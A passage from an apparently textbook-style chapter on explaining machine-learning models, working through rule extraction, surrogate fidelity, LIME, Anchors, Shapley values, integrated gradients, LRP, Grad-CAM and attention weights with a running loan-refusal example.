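The boxes can also overlap. In the best rule set that Núñez and colleagues printed for classifying irises, a flower with sepals 6 cm long and 3 cm wide and petals 5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide satisfies the rules for both *versicolour* and *virginica*, so a reader would need to know which rule takes priority. Each rule also has a condition on every input, which is manageable with four measurements but not with hundreds.

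Martens and co-authors explain a method that Fung and colleagues developed for support vector machines with linear kernels. It rescales the inputs to run from 0 to 1 and looks for a box that lies wholly on one side of the boundary and touches it with one corner. It chooses either the box with the largest volume or the one that contains the most training cases. The box becomes a rule, and the method repeats the search in the regions around it.

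Suppose a bank grants loans when an applicant's debt score and missed-payment score, each between 0 and 1, add up to less than 1. The largest box that fits inside this approval region gives the rule "grant if both scores are below 0.5", which covers half the region. Two more boxes bring the coverage to three-quarters, and another four bring it to seven-eighths. No finite number of boxes covers the whole region, because its boundary slopes while the sides of the boxes are horizontal or vertical, so the remaining applicants need a default decision. The extracted rules are therefore longer than the original rule and less complete. A linear support vector machine already has one readable weight per input, so extracting rules from it is worthwhile only for readers who find simple conditions easier to understand than weighted sums.

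*Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (Martens, Baesens and colleagues, 2007) compared several extraction techniques, including TREPAN. Across the datasets, which included credit scoring and medical diagnosis, the extracted rules lost only a small percentage of the support vector machines' performance. This supports a bank using the rules to make its decisions, but not keeping the machine and quoting the rules to refused applicants, because equally accurate models can refuse different people.

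Even accurate extracted rules can be hard to use. The chapter by Martens and co-authors gives a credit-scoring example from a method called Re-RX. One rule applies to people who have been clients for less than five years, want something other than a private loan, apply with at least one other person and own real estate. It rates them as good if savings + 1.11 × income − 38,249.74 × insurance − 0.46 × debt is greater than −1,939,300. The conditions before the formula are clear, but few people could say how to satisfy the formula itself. In an experiment reported in the chapter, people answered questions faster and more accurately with decision tables than with trees or written rules. In every format, they gave far fewer correct answers about the more complex models, so there is little point in extracting a large rule set for people to read.

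### Why an exact tree can be too large to read

Some networks can be turned into trees without losing fidelity. Once we know which ReLU units output 0 and which pass their input on, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) use this to build a tree that tests one hidden unit at each level and has a weighted sum at the end of each path.

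The refusal network has one ReLU unit, so its exact tree tests only whether 1 − x1 − x2 is greater than 0. If so, the score is x1 + x2 + 0.3·x3. Otherwise, it is 1 + 0.3·x3. The tree reproduces every score of the network as well as every decision.

Each additional hidden unit can double the number of paths. Nguyen and colleagues experimented with networks that had two hidden layers of five units, which allows up to 1,024 paths. A network with 100 hidden units, still very small by modern standards, allows more than 10³⁰. Their method deletes paths whose conditions contradict each other, which helps when there are few inputs. With two inputs, the five units of the first layer correspond to five lines that divide a plane into at most 16 regions, so at least half of the 32 on-and-off patterns for that layer are impossible. With five or more inputs, all 32 can occur.

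The tests are also hard to read, because each one compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and a path through the tree for one of these ten-unit networks contains ten of them. A reader who could not follow the network would probably not follow this tree either, even though it is completely faithful. Nguyen and colleagues propose a smaller alternative, Extended C-Net, which fits an ordinary tree to the values of the last hidden layer and then uses the network's weights to translate the tree's tests into tests on the original inputs. It produced the most compact trees in their comparison, but the exact conversion preserved fidelity better.

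### How a surrogate can score 100% and miss an input

A simpler surrogate for the refusal network refuses applicants who have a missed payment and approves the rest. It agrees with the network on six of the eight possible inputs, a fidelity of 75%. It disagrees with the network on applicants who have high debt but no missed payment. A surrogate that refuses everyone also has a fidelity of 75%, so fidelity means little unless it is compared with that of a constant output.

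Suppose that in the bank's records, every applicant with a missed payment also has high debt, and everyone without a missed payment has low debt. The one-test tree then agrees with the network on every recorded case, so its measured fidelity is 100% even though it leaves out high debt. Holding back some records for testing does not reveal the problem, because the two inputs coincide in those records too. A tree that tests only for high debt would also score 100%, and the records give no reason to prefer either tree.

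An applicant could discover the error by acting on the explanation and still being refused the loan. If she clears her missed payment but keeps her debt, the tree predicts approval, but the network's output is a rejection. Her change creates a case that was absent from the data used to check the explanation.

Running the network on artificial cases exposes the error, provided that the two inputs vary separately in those cases. TREPAN, as Craven and Shavlik describe it, draws each input's value from that input's overall frequencies. On the branch for applicants without missed payments, it would therefore generate some applicants with high debt, find that the network refuses them and add a test for debt. Martens and co-authors call this sampling a shortcoming because it ignores dependencies between inputs. They describe a refinement in which TREPAN uses the frequencies among the training cases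 that reach a branch, if they differ significantly from those above it. Every training case on this branch has low debt, so the refined version would generate only low-debt applicants and could miss the second reason for refusal.

Whether realistic sampling is better depends on how the surrogate will be used. An auditor who wants to summarise the bank's past decisions can reasonably test the surrogate on its past applicants. An applicant who wants to know what would happen if she changed something needs a surrogate that also matches the network on unfamiliar combinations of inputs. In either case, a fidelity figure should come with a description of the cases used to measure it.

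### Fitting a simple model around one case

A local surrogate gives up on imitating the whole model and tries to match it near one input. The best-known method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which the computer scientists Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, the sum runs over sampled cases z, π(z) gives more weight to cases close to the one being explained, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Usually g is a weighted sum of a few inputs. A common choice for the weight is π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the original case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

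In practice, LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the opaque model on them, weights them by closeness and fits g. For a photograph it blanks out patches, and for a text it deletes words, so that g can refer to things a person recognises. The fitted coefficients are the explanation. (With a particular choice of weights, the same regression becomes KernelSHAP, a way of dividing the score among the inputs.)

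For applicant (1,1,1), whose true score is 1.3, one can do the fit by hand. Giving equal weight to all eight possible inputs yields

g = 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.3·x3

This model predicts a score of 1.55 for her. Its R², the share of the variation in scores it accounts for, is about 0.70, and its predictions are off by 0.25 on each of the eight inputs.

A narrower neighbourhood might contain only the applicant and the three cases that each remove one of her problems. Only removing the short history changes her score, lowering it to 1.0. The fitted coefficients are now (0, 0, 0.3) with an intercept of 1. This surrogate matches the network exactly on all four cases but gives zero weight to both problems that led to her refusal.

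Between these extremes, the coefficients change smoothly with the width. Suppose that a case's weight is multiplied by w for every input on which it differs from the applicant, as happens with the exponential weight above when d² is the number of differing inputs. The coefficients for a missed payment and for high debt are then both w/(1 + w).

| Weight factor per difference (w) | Missed payment | High debt | Short history | Predicted score for (1,1,1) |
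|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all cases equal) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 1.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.31 |
| Single changes only | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, the prediction for the applicant improves, and short history overtakes the other two inputs once w falls below about 0.43. The network has not changed, so the ranking of her problems depends partly on a setting the user chose, and many users will leave it at its default.

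The coefficients at both extremes are correct, but they summarize different things. In the narrow fit, 0 means that removing the missed payment alone would not change her score. In the wide fit, 0.5 is the average effect of a missed payment. A missed payment adds 1 to an applicant's score if they do not have high debt and nothing if they do, so no applicant's score changes by 0.5. She cannot learn from either set of coefficients that she has to fix both problems, because a weighted sum gives each input a fixed effect and cannot represent a condition that depends on two inputs together. Nguyen and colleagues make a related point, that simple local models can have low fidelity where the opaque model is highly nonlinear.

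Changing the form of the surrogate can help more than adjusting the width. LORE, another local method, generates a neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters cases, and then fits a decision tree to it. The tree supplies a rule for the decision and counterfactuals, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe. If the neighbourhood included applicants with neither problem, a two-test tree could show that (1,1,1) gets the loan only if both problems are removed. If it included only single changes, the network would refuse every applicant in it, and the tree would have no approvals to separate from refusals.

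### Why repeated runs can differ

LIME normally draws its cases at random, so running it twice on the same applicant can give different coefficients. Suppose it draws 25 cases from the eight possible inputs, each equally likely, and weights them equally. The coefficients will typically be within about 0.1 of 0.5 for a missed payment and 0.3 for short history. In roughly 8% of runs, short history will have the larger coefficient. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 draws.

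This variation occurs because the weighted sum fits poorly. The network always gives the same score for the same input, so if that score were a weighted sum of the inputs, LIME without a complexity penalty would recover the same coefficients from any sample varied enough to determine them. Large differences between runs are therefore a warning that g has the wrong form for the neighbourhood. Fixing the random seed hides these differences without improving the fit.

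Nguyen and colleagues list several variants of LIME that aim to reduce the instability, including s-LIME and OptiLIME. Drawing more cases also reduces it but requires more runs of the model. Even stable coefficients can still depend on the width, since every row of the table above shows what LIME would converge to with unlimited draws. Anyone using LIME should therefore repeat it with different seeds to check that it has drawn enough cases, and with different widths to check whether the ranking changes.

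### Finding a rule that holds a decision in place

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin followed LIME in 2018 with Anchors, which explains a decision with a rule instead of coefficients. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of the applicant's own input values that nearly always keeps the decision the same when the other inputs vary. The method starts with an empty rule and adds conditions. It runs the model on sampled cases to estimate each candidate rule's precision, the share of matching cases that get the same decision. Among the rules that reach a chosen precision, such as 95%, it looks for one with high coverage, meaning it applies to many cases.

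For applicant (1,1,1), with all eight inputs equally likely, the candidates compare as follows.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 75% | 100% |
| Short history | 75% | 50% |
| Missed payment | 100% | 50% |
| High debt | 100% | 50% |

Anchors would correctly reject short history, which LIME ranked first in the narrow neighbourhoods. The two methods were explaining different outputs, since LIME was fitting the score here and Anchors uses only the decision. An anchor's conditions also define which cases it applies to, whereas a LIME coefficient doesn't show where it applies.

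The applicant could still misread the result. "Missed payment" and "high debt" are equally good anchors, and the method may report only one. If it reports that a missed payment is enough for refusal, she may conclude that clearing it will get her the loan. But the rule does not cover applicants without missed payments, and the network would still refuse her because of her debt.

Precision, like fidelity, depends on the sampled cases. Another bank's model might refuse applicants with missed payments unless they have been customers for more than 30 years. If such customers make up 2% of the sampled cases with missed payments, the rule "missed payment, therefore refuse" has a precision of 98% and passes a 95% threshold, even though it is wrong for every one of them. Other methods search for sufficient reasons, the smallest sets of input values that fix a decision whatever the other inputs are.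 These methods rule out such exceptions by proof instead of sampling.

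## Dividing a score among the inputs

An anchor identifies inputs that keep a decision from changing, while feature attribution gives every input a number for how much it contributed. Many attribution methods take the difference between the model's score for the case being explained and its score for a reference case, called the baseline, and divide it among the inputs.

For applicant (1,1,1), a natural baseline is an applicant with none of her problems. The refusal network gives her a score of 1.3 and the baseline applicant 0, so the difference to divide among her inputs is 1.3. Short credit history accounts for 0.3 of it. The other 1.0 is harder to divide, because either the missed payment or the high debt would have raised the score by 1 on its own.

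Shapley values divide the difference by running the model on mixtures of the two applicants. Gradient methods measure how steeply the score responds to each input. A related group of methods passes the score backwards through the network's layers.

### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for players to share what they earn together. To apply it to a model, an analyst starts with the baseline applicant, switches her inputs one at a time to the values of the applicant in question, and records how much the score changes at each step. The analyst repeats this in every possible order and averages the changes for each input.

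Three inputs can be added in six orders. In three of them, the missed payment comes before the high debt and raises the score by 1. In the other three, the debt has already raised the score, so the missed payment adds nothing. The averages over all six orders are 0.5 for the missed payment, 0.5 for the debt and 0.3 for the short history.

The usual formula groups the orders by coalition, which is the set S of inputs already changed when input i's turn comes. Here v(S) is the score with only those inputs changed, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out i:

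φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The calculation for the missed payment is as follows.

| Already changed | Weight | Score before | Score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High debt | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Short history | 1/6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| High debt and short history | 1/3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

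The weighted sum is 1/3 + 1/6, or 0.5.

People usually justify Shapley values by four axioms. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the whole difference. Dummy requires an input that never changes the output to get 0. Symmetry requires two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles in the function to get equal attributions. Linearity requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sums of the two models' attributions. When each input is either present or absent, Shapley values are the only division that satisfies all four axioms.

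For the refusal network, the axioms determine each input's share without any averaging. Linearity lets the 0.3·x3 term be treated separately from the rest. The dummy and efficiency axioms then assign its 0.3 to short history and leave 1.0 for the other two inputs. Symmetry, a fairness rule, splits that 1.0 equally, so each input's 0.5 depends on this rule as well as on the network.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known version of the method. They argued that three properties single out Shapley values without symmetry: the numbers add up to the score being divided, missing inputs get 0, and an input's number never falls when its effect on the model grows. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample that adds the inputs in one fixed order. On the refusal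 network, taking the missed payment first, then debt, then history gives (1, 0, 0.3). This division has all three properties but puts the whole blame for the refusal on the missed payment, so symmetry is needed to rule it out.

### Estimating the values with fewer runs

The formula uses the score for every coalition, and n inputs have 2ⁿ coalitions: eight for the refusal network and more than a million for a model with 20 inputs. Shortcuts exist for linear models, decision trees and some support vector machines. For neural networks, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that the exact calculation is intractable in general, even with a single fixed baseline. They also found that an ensemble of trees allows a fast exact calculation if it adds up the trees' outputs, but not if it takes a majority vote. These are worst-case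 results, so the calculation may be easier for a particular network.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values for any model from a sample of coalitions.

1. Draw coalitions at random.
2. For each one, build an input that takes the coalition's values from the applicant and the rest from the baseline, and run the model on it.
3. Fit a weighted sum of yes-or-no variables, one per input, that show whether the input is in the coalition. Force the sum to equal the baseline's score when all are 0 and the applicant's score when all are 1.
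4. In the fit, give a coalition of s inputs the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression as LIME, with different weights. When the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. On the refusal network, the six coalitions that are neither empty nor full have equal weight, and the fit gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). LIME's equal-weight fit had the same coefficients but predicted 1.55 for the applicant. KernelSHAP predicts exactly 1.3 for her, though its fit is still off by 0.5 on four of those six coalitions.

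LIME gives more weight to cases that resemble the applicant. KernelSHAP gives a coalition of one input the same weight as a coalition of all but one, so cases close to the baseline count as much as cases close to her. Middle-sized coalitions count least. With 20 inputs, a coalition of one has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. KernelSHAP is local in that it explains one output, but its explanation also reflects the model's behaviour away from the applicant.

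*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) reduces the error from sampling with a small change. Its method, Leverage SHAP, picks a coalition size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a coalition of that size. On average, its error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP software. Musco and Witter also proved that the number of runs needed for a given quality of fit grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. The guarantee depends on how well a weighted sum can fit the model, so it allows larger errors when inputs interact strongly, as missed payments and debt do here.

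### What stands in for an absent input

A network cannot run with an input missing, so something has to fill the gap. There are three common choices for v(S):

- With a fixed baseline, the missing inputs take the values of one reference case.
- With an interventional average, they take the values of each case in a background set in turn, and v(S) is the average score.
- With a conditional average, v(S) is the model's average score over cases that share the applicant's values on the inputs in S.

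Suppose the bank replaces the problem-free baseline with a background in which half the applicants are (0,0,0) and half are (1,1,0). The applicant's values are still (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) when measured against (0,0,0), but they are (0, 0, 0.3) when measured against (1,1,0), who has the same missed payment and debt. The interventional values are the average of the two, (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), so short history now ranks first even though the network and the applicant are unchanged. With any mix of these two types, short history ranks first whenever fewer than 60% of the background is free of problems.

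Both rankings are correct for their own comparisons. The background's average score is 0.5, so the second set of numbers divides 0.8 instead of 1.3. These numbers show why she scored higher than a group in which half the people were already in trouble. A bank that reported only "short credit history: 0.3, the largest factor" would leave out the comparison that makes the statement true.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline to suit the person who will use the explanation. If an applicant can't change an input, the baseline can use her own value for it. For someone who cannot quickly lengthen her credit history, the baseline would be (0,0,1), and the attributions become (0.5, 0.5, 0). Short history also gets zero if we explain the decision instead of the score. With refusal counted as 1 and approval as 0, the original baseline gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), because short history never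 changes the decision. Anyone reporting an attribution therefore needs to state at least which output it divides and which baseline it uses.

### How an unused input can get credit

Conditional averages can give credit to an input that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that has two yes-or-no inputs and returns the first, f = x1. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each value is equally common. For the case (1,1), the four scores are as follows.

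| Known inputs | Conditional average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two averages differ in the third row. Among cases with x2 = 1, x1 is always 1 too, so learning x2 raises the conditional average. Each input then gets a Shapley value of 0.25. The interventional average draws x1 from the whole population, whatever the value of x2, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.

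Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but conditional averages still gave those seven credit. Conditional averages also need enough matching cases. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, knowing any one of them identifies that patient, and all ten inputs get equal credit whatever the model does. In the loan example, nobody in the mixed background has a short history, so the conditional average for an applicant with a short history is undefined.

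Interventional averages have a different drawback, which is that they run the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as x1 = 0 with x2 = 1 in Janzing and colleagues' example. The model's output on such combinations may mean little. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticizes the interventional version for this, and the conditional version for needing an extra model of how the inputs are related.

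Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, so an explanation should be based on what happens when an input is set to a value. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP values with conditional averages and treated the interventional version as an approximation that assumes independent inputs. Marzouk and colleagues note that KernelSHAP typically computes the interventional values.

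Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including both inventors of SHAP, think the choice depends on the purpose (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020). In one experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults at LendingClub, a lending website. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of the top-ranked inputs with their averages. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

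Part of this result follows from the mathematics. In a weighted-sum model, the interventional value of an input is its weight times its distance from the average. Setting that input to the average lowers the score by exactly this amount, so no other ranking could have done better. In the refusal network, where inputs interact, the missed payment has a value of 0.5, but removing it alone changes nothing.

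Conditional averages did better in their other experiment. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They trained a linear model that tends to keep only one of several correlated genes. Conditional values spread credit to the correlated genes that the model had dropped, so they recovered more of the true 40. But training a linear model that instead spreads its weights over correlated genes also helped when they used interventional values. A biologist may therefore get better results by changing the model than by changing how it is explained.

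In an audit, conditional values could give credit to race in a model that never receives it, because race correlates with inputs that the model does use. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to detect hidden dependence, though they add that a plain analysis of correlations can also find it. An auditor who took the credit as proof that the model takes race as an input would repeat ProPublica's mistake with COMPAS.

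### How far two Shapley programs agree

In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) tested whether programs that compute Shapley values produce similar results on realistic models. They trained models to predict whether a chemical compound is active against a given protein. For each of ten proteins, they used between 1,305 and 3,858 active compounds and an equal number of presumed inactive ones. Each compound had 2,048 yes-or-no inputs that recorded fragments of its structure. The models were random forests, small neural networks and support vector machines with two different kernels, and all were highly accurate.

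For random forests, KernelSHAP's values had a correlation of 0.97 with those from a Shapley method designed for that type of model. For the other three types of model, KernelSHAP did not agree closely with the method designed for each type. Its values for the two kinds of support vector machine had a correlation of 0.94 with each other, so they agreed more closely with each other than with the values from the methods designed for those machines.

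Some of the disagreement may arise because KernelSHAP samples only a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ coalitions. The methods for support vector machines compute exact values, but on a logarithmic scale, so the results may also differ because the methods divide different quantities. The study does not separate these causes. When Lamens and Bajorath retrained the models on only the top-ranked inputs, accuracy was similar whichever method had ranked them, so both methods found useful inputs even though they assigned them different values.

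The results undermine the common assumption that any program with "SHAP" in its name computes roughly the same thing. They don't overturn Lundberg and Lee's finding that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs than earlier sampling methods. The data are molecular, and the size of the disagreement between programs may differ for photographs or text.

### Following the slope

KernelSHAP has to run the model many times for each case, which is slow for a photograph with thousands of pixels. The gradient is faster to compute. It is a list of slopes, one per input, each showing how fast the score changes as that input moves slightly from its current value. Neural-network software can compute all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network.

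For applicant (1,1,1), the quantity inside the refusal network's ReLU unit, 1 − x1 − x2, is −1. A slight change to x1 or x2 leaves it negative and the unit's output at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.3). Setting each input to 0 in turn and measuring how far the score falls also gives (0, 0, 0.3), because either problem alone is enough to keep the unit's output at 0. Both methods assign a nonzero value only to short history, the one input that never affects the decision.

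The gradient can miss a cause even when there is only one. An applicant with a missed payment, low debt and a short history gives the ReLU unit an input of exactly 0, where its slope jumps. Most software treats the slope there as 0, so it reports (0, 0, 0.3) again. Deletion does find the cause, since removing the missed payment would lower her score from 1.3 to 0.3 and get her the loan.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, add up slopes along a path instead of measuring them at one point. The path runs straight from the baseline b to the case x:

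IGi = (xi − bi) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xi dα

On the path from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), the inputs at stage α are (α, α, α), so the ReLU unit outputs 1 − 2α until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The slope for the missed payment is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, which averages 0.5. The slope for debt is the same, and the slope for short history is 0.3 throughout, so the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). In practice, the software averages the gradients at points along the path, and the user can check the approximation by seeing whether the resulting numbers add up to the difference in scores.

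This matches the Shapley values, but it is not independent support for them, because integrated gradients also have the four properties that determine the answer for this network. The two methods give different answers when the inputs differ in size. Suppose the bank records debt on a scale from 0 to 1, and an applicant has a missed payment and a debt of 0.5. Ignoring short history, her score is 1. The Shapley values assign 0.75 to the missed payment and 0.25 to debt, while integrated gradients assign 0.67 and 0.33.

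Sundararajan and Najmi attribute the difference to how each method changes the inputs. Shapley values switch each input fully from its old value to its new one, in every order, while integrated gradients move all the inputs together. Their paper also shows that each method is the only one that satisfies its own longer list of axioms, so the axioms do not determine which is better. For a photograph with a black baseline, integrated gradients use darker versions of the picture, which look more natural than the mixtures of black and original pixels that Shapley values require. For yes-or-no inputs, integrated gradients use impossible cases, such as an applicant with half a missed payment, that were not in the network's training data. Integrated gradients also need a model with slopes, so they do not work on ensembles of trees.

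Because of the factor (xi − bi), an input equal to its baseline always scores 0. With a black baseline, the black parts of a photograph score 0 even if the network relies on them to recognise a black object. Repeating the calculation with another baseline, such as a blurred copy of the photograph, can reveal their contribution.

### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. A unit that has received some of the score, called its relevance, passes it on to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

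Ri = Σj (ai · wij / zj) · Rj

Here ai is the output of unit i, wij is the weight of its connection to unit j, and zj is the sum, including unit j's constant, to which unit j applies its nonlinear function. Versions of LRP differ mainly in how they treat constants, negative contributions and values of zj near 0.

The refusal network's score for (1,1,1) is 1 − 0 + 0.3, with 1 from the constant, 0 from the ReLU unit and 0.3 from short history. The ReLU unit has no relevance to pass back, so the missed payment and the debt get 0. The result is (0, 0, 0.3), and the other 1.0 stays with the constant, which means nothing to an applicant. This result matches the gradient because the two methods are related. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that for ReLU networks without constants, a common form of LRP is the same as multiplying each input by its slope.

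LRP gives the two causes no credit because it compares every unit with 0, and the ReLU unit affects the score here by being switched off, which makes its output 0. DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each unit with its own output on a baseline input. With (0,0,0) as the baseline, the ReLU unit's output falls from 1 to 0, and DeepLIFT divides the resulting rise in the score between the two inputs responsible, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every unit's reference output set to 0.

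Backward methods can also depend on how someone wrote the network down. The formula

s = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.3·x3

gives the same score as the refusal network for every applicant. Take a version of LRP that leaves constants out of the shares, so that the whole score reaches the inputs. On the original network it gives (0, 0, 1.3), because short history is the only thing left that contributes to the output. On the rewritten network it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

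Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot differ in this way, because they depend only on the function the network computes. Someone studying how a particular network works might want an explanation that also depends on its wiring. But (0, 0, 1.3) would be a poor explanation of the original network's wiring too, since it gives short history more than four times the amount it adds.

### What each number answers

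The methods give different numbers for applicant (1,1,1) because they answer different questions.

| Method | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0,0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | Averaged over all orders of turning a problem-free applicant into this one, how much does changing this input raise the score? |
| Shapley values, half (0,0,0) and half (1,1,0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) | What is the same average when the starting applicant is equally likely to be either of these two? |
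| Plain gradient | (0, 0, 0.3) | How fast does the score change if this input moves slightly and the others stay put? |
| Deleting one input | (0, 0, 0.3) | How far does the score fall if this input alone becomes 0? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0,0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | If all the inputs rise together from the baseline, how much of the rise in the score comes through this one? |
| LRP with constants included | (0, 0, 0.3) | How much of the score traces back to this input, with every unit measured from 0? |

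The applicant wants to know what she must change to get the loan, which none of these questions asks. She has to fix both problems, but she cannot learn this from the numbers, for the same reason that she could not learn it from LIME's coefficients.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, which resemble sufficient reasons, and treats both as valid views of what an explanation should show. Her refusal has two such subsets, the missed payment alone and the high debt alone. The Shapley values summarise many hypothetical applicants, while the subsets describe what is enough to refuse this one. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no method can meet every reasonable requirement at once. They conclude that every attribution rests on assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions with the numbers.

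### Heat maps from Grad-CAM

Scores for individual pixels are hard to read, so for photographs people often use Grad-CAM, which scores regions instead. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids of numbers called feature maps. Each map shows where in the picture one kind of pattern occurs.

1. Choose a class, such as "dog", and a layer near the end of the network.
2. Compute the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer.
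3. Average the slopes over each map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative totals with 0.
5. Stretch the resulting grid over the photograph as a heat map.

Suppose two maps are each zero everywhere except in one cell. The first has a 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5, and the second has a 3 at the bottom right and a weight of −0.2. The totals are 2 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right. The second pattern counted against "dog", so step 4 removes it and the heat map shows only the top left.

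The heat map shows only where in the picture this layer detected patterns that, on average, push the class score up. Its values do not add up to the score. The map is also coarse, since a typical last layer has 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. Because the weights are slopes, a pattern can get a weight near 0 when another pattern would have been enough on its own, as happened with the missed payment and the debt.

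Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* that a saliency map is not a complete explanation, because the viewer has to supply an interpretation, such as "the network focused on the ears". The same bright patch would also fit "the network focused on the fur" or "on the edge between the dog and the grass". Researchers can randomise the network's parameters to check whether a map depends on what the network has learned, but this does not show which interpretation is right.

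### Why attention weights are not attributions

Many language models contain attention weights, which look like ready-made attributions. In a transformer, the design behind most of these models, a list of numbers represents each word or piece of a word. At each attention step, the model updates a word's list with a weighted average of numbers computed from the words it can draw on. The attention weights used in this average are positive and add up to 1, so a weight of 0.9 can seem to mean that a word contributed 90%.

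A word's contribution to the average also depends on the number that its weight multiplies. If one word has a weight of 0.9 and a number of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a number of 5, the weighted average is 0.5, all of which comes from the second word. Attention weights also can't be negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the output.

After the early layers, the numbers stored at a word's position also contain information from other words. A large attention weight on "not" in a late layer may therefore reflect information that came from elsewhere in the sentence. Each layer also has many sets of attention weights, and later steps may not use what some of them produce.

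*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language models, lists the use of attention as explanation as a matter of debate. Its authors also warn that a model does not necessarily use all the information it contains. Attention weights show how one step mixed its inputs, but measuring a word's contribution to the final output requires following its effect through the rest of the network, for example by deleting the word and running the model again. As in the loan example, deletion can miss an input's contribution when another input has a similar effect. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", deleting either word may leave the score unchanged.

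## Using the internal structure of a support vector machine

Attention weights are part of a network's calculation, but they don't measure what each word contributed. A support vector machine also has weights that look like explanations, one per input if its kernel is linear and one per stored case otherwise. Some of these can be taken at face value, but others are useful only after someone rearranges the formula.

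### The weights of a linear machine

With a linear kernel, an input's weight is how much the score rises when that input rises by 1 and the others stay the same. The weight depends on the input's units (0.002 per euro of debt is the same as 2 per thousand euros), so analysts usually rescale the inputs to a common spread before comparing weights.

An input can have a large weight even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues warned neuroscientists about this in 2014. Suppose one sensor on the scalp records a brain signal s that differs between two mental tasks, plus noise n from blinking, while a second sensor records only the noise. The inputs are x1 = s + n and x2 = n. A machine can recover the signal exactly by computing x1 − x2. The second sensor then has a weight of −1, equal in size to the first sensor's, although it records nothing about the task.

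Their remedy is to measure how each input varies together with the machine's output, which here is s. If the signal and the noise are independent, x2 does not vary with the output, and the result is (1, 0) instead of the weights (1, −1). The weights describe the machine accurately, but it is a mistake to treat them as facts about the brain. A researcher looking for the active brain region therefore needs (1, 0), while an engineer deciding whether to unplug the second sensor needs the weights, because without that sensor the output would be s + n.

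A nomogram is a one-page chart of a linear support vector machine. Each input has a scale that converts its value into points, and a final scale converts the total into a score or a probability. The chart is exact whenever the score is a sum of separate effects, one per input, even if some of the effects are curved.

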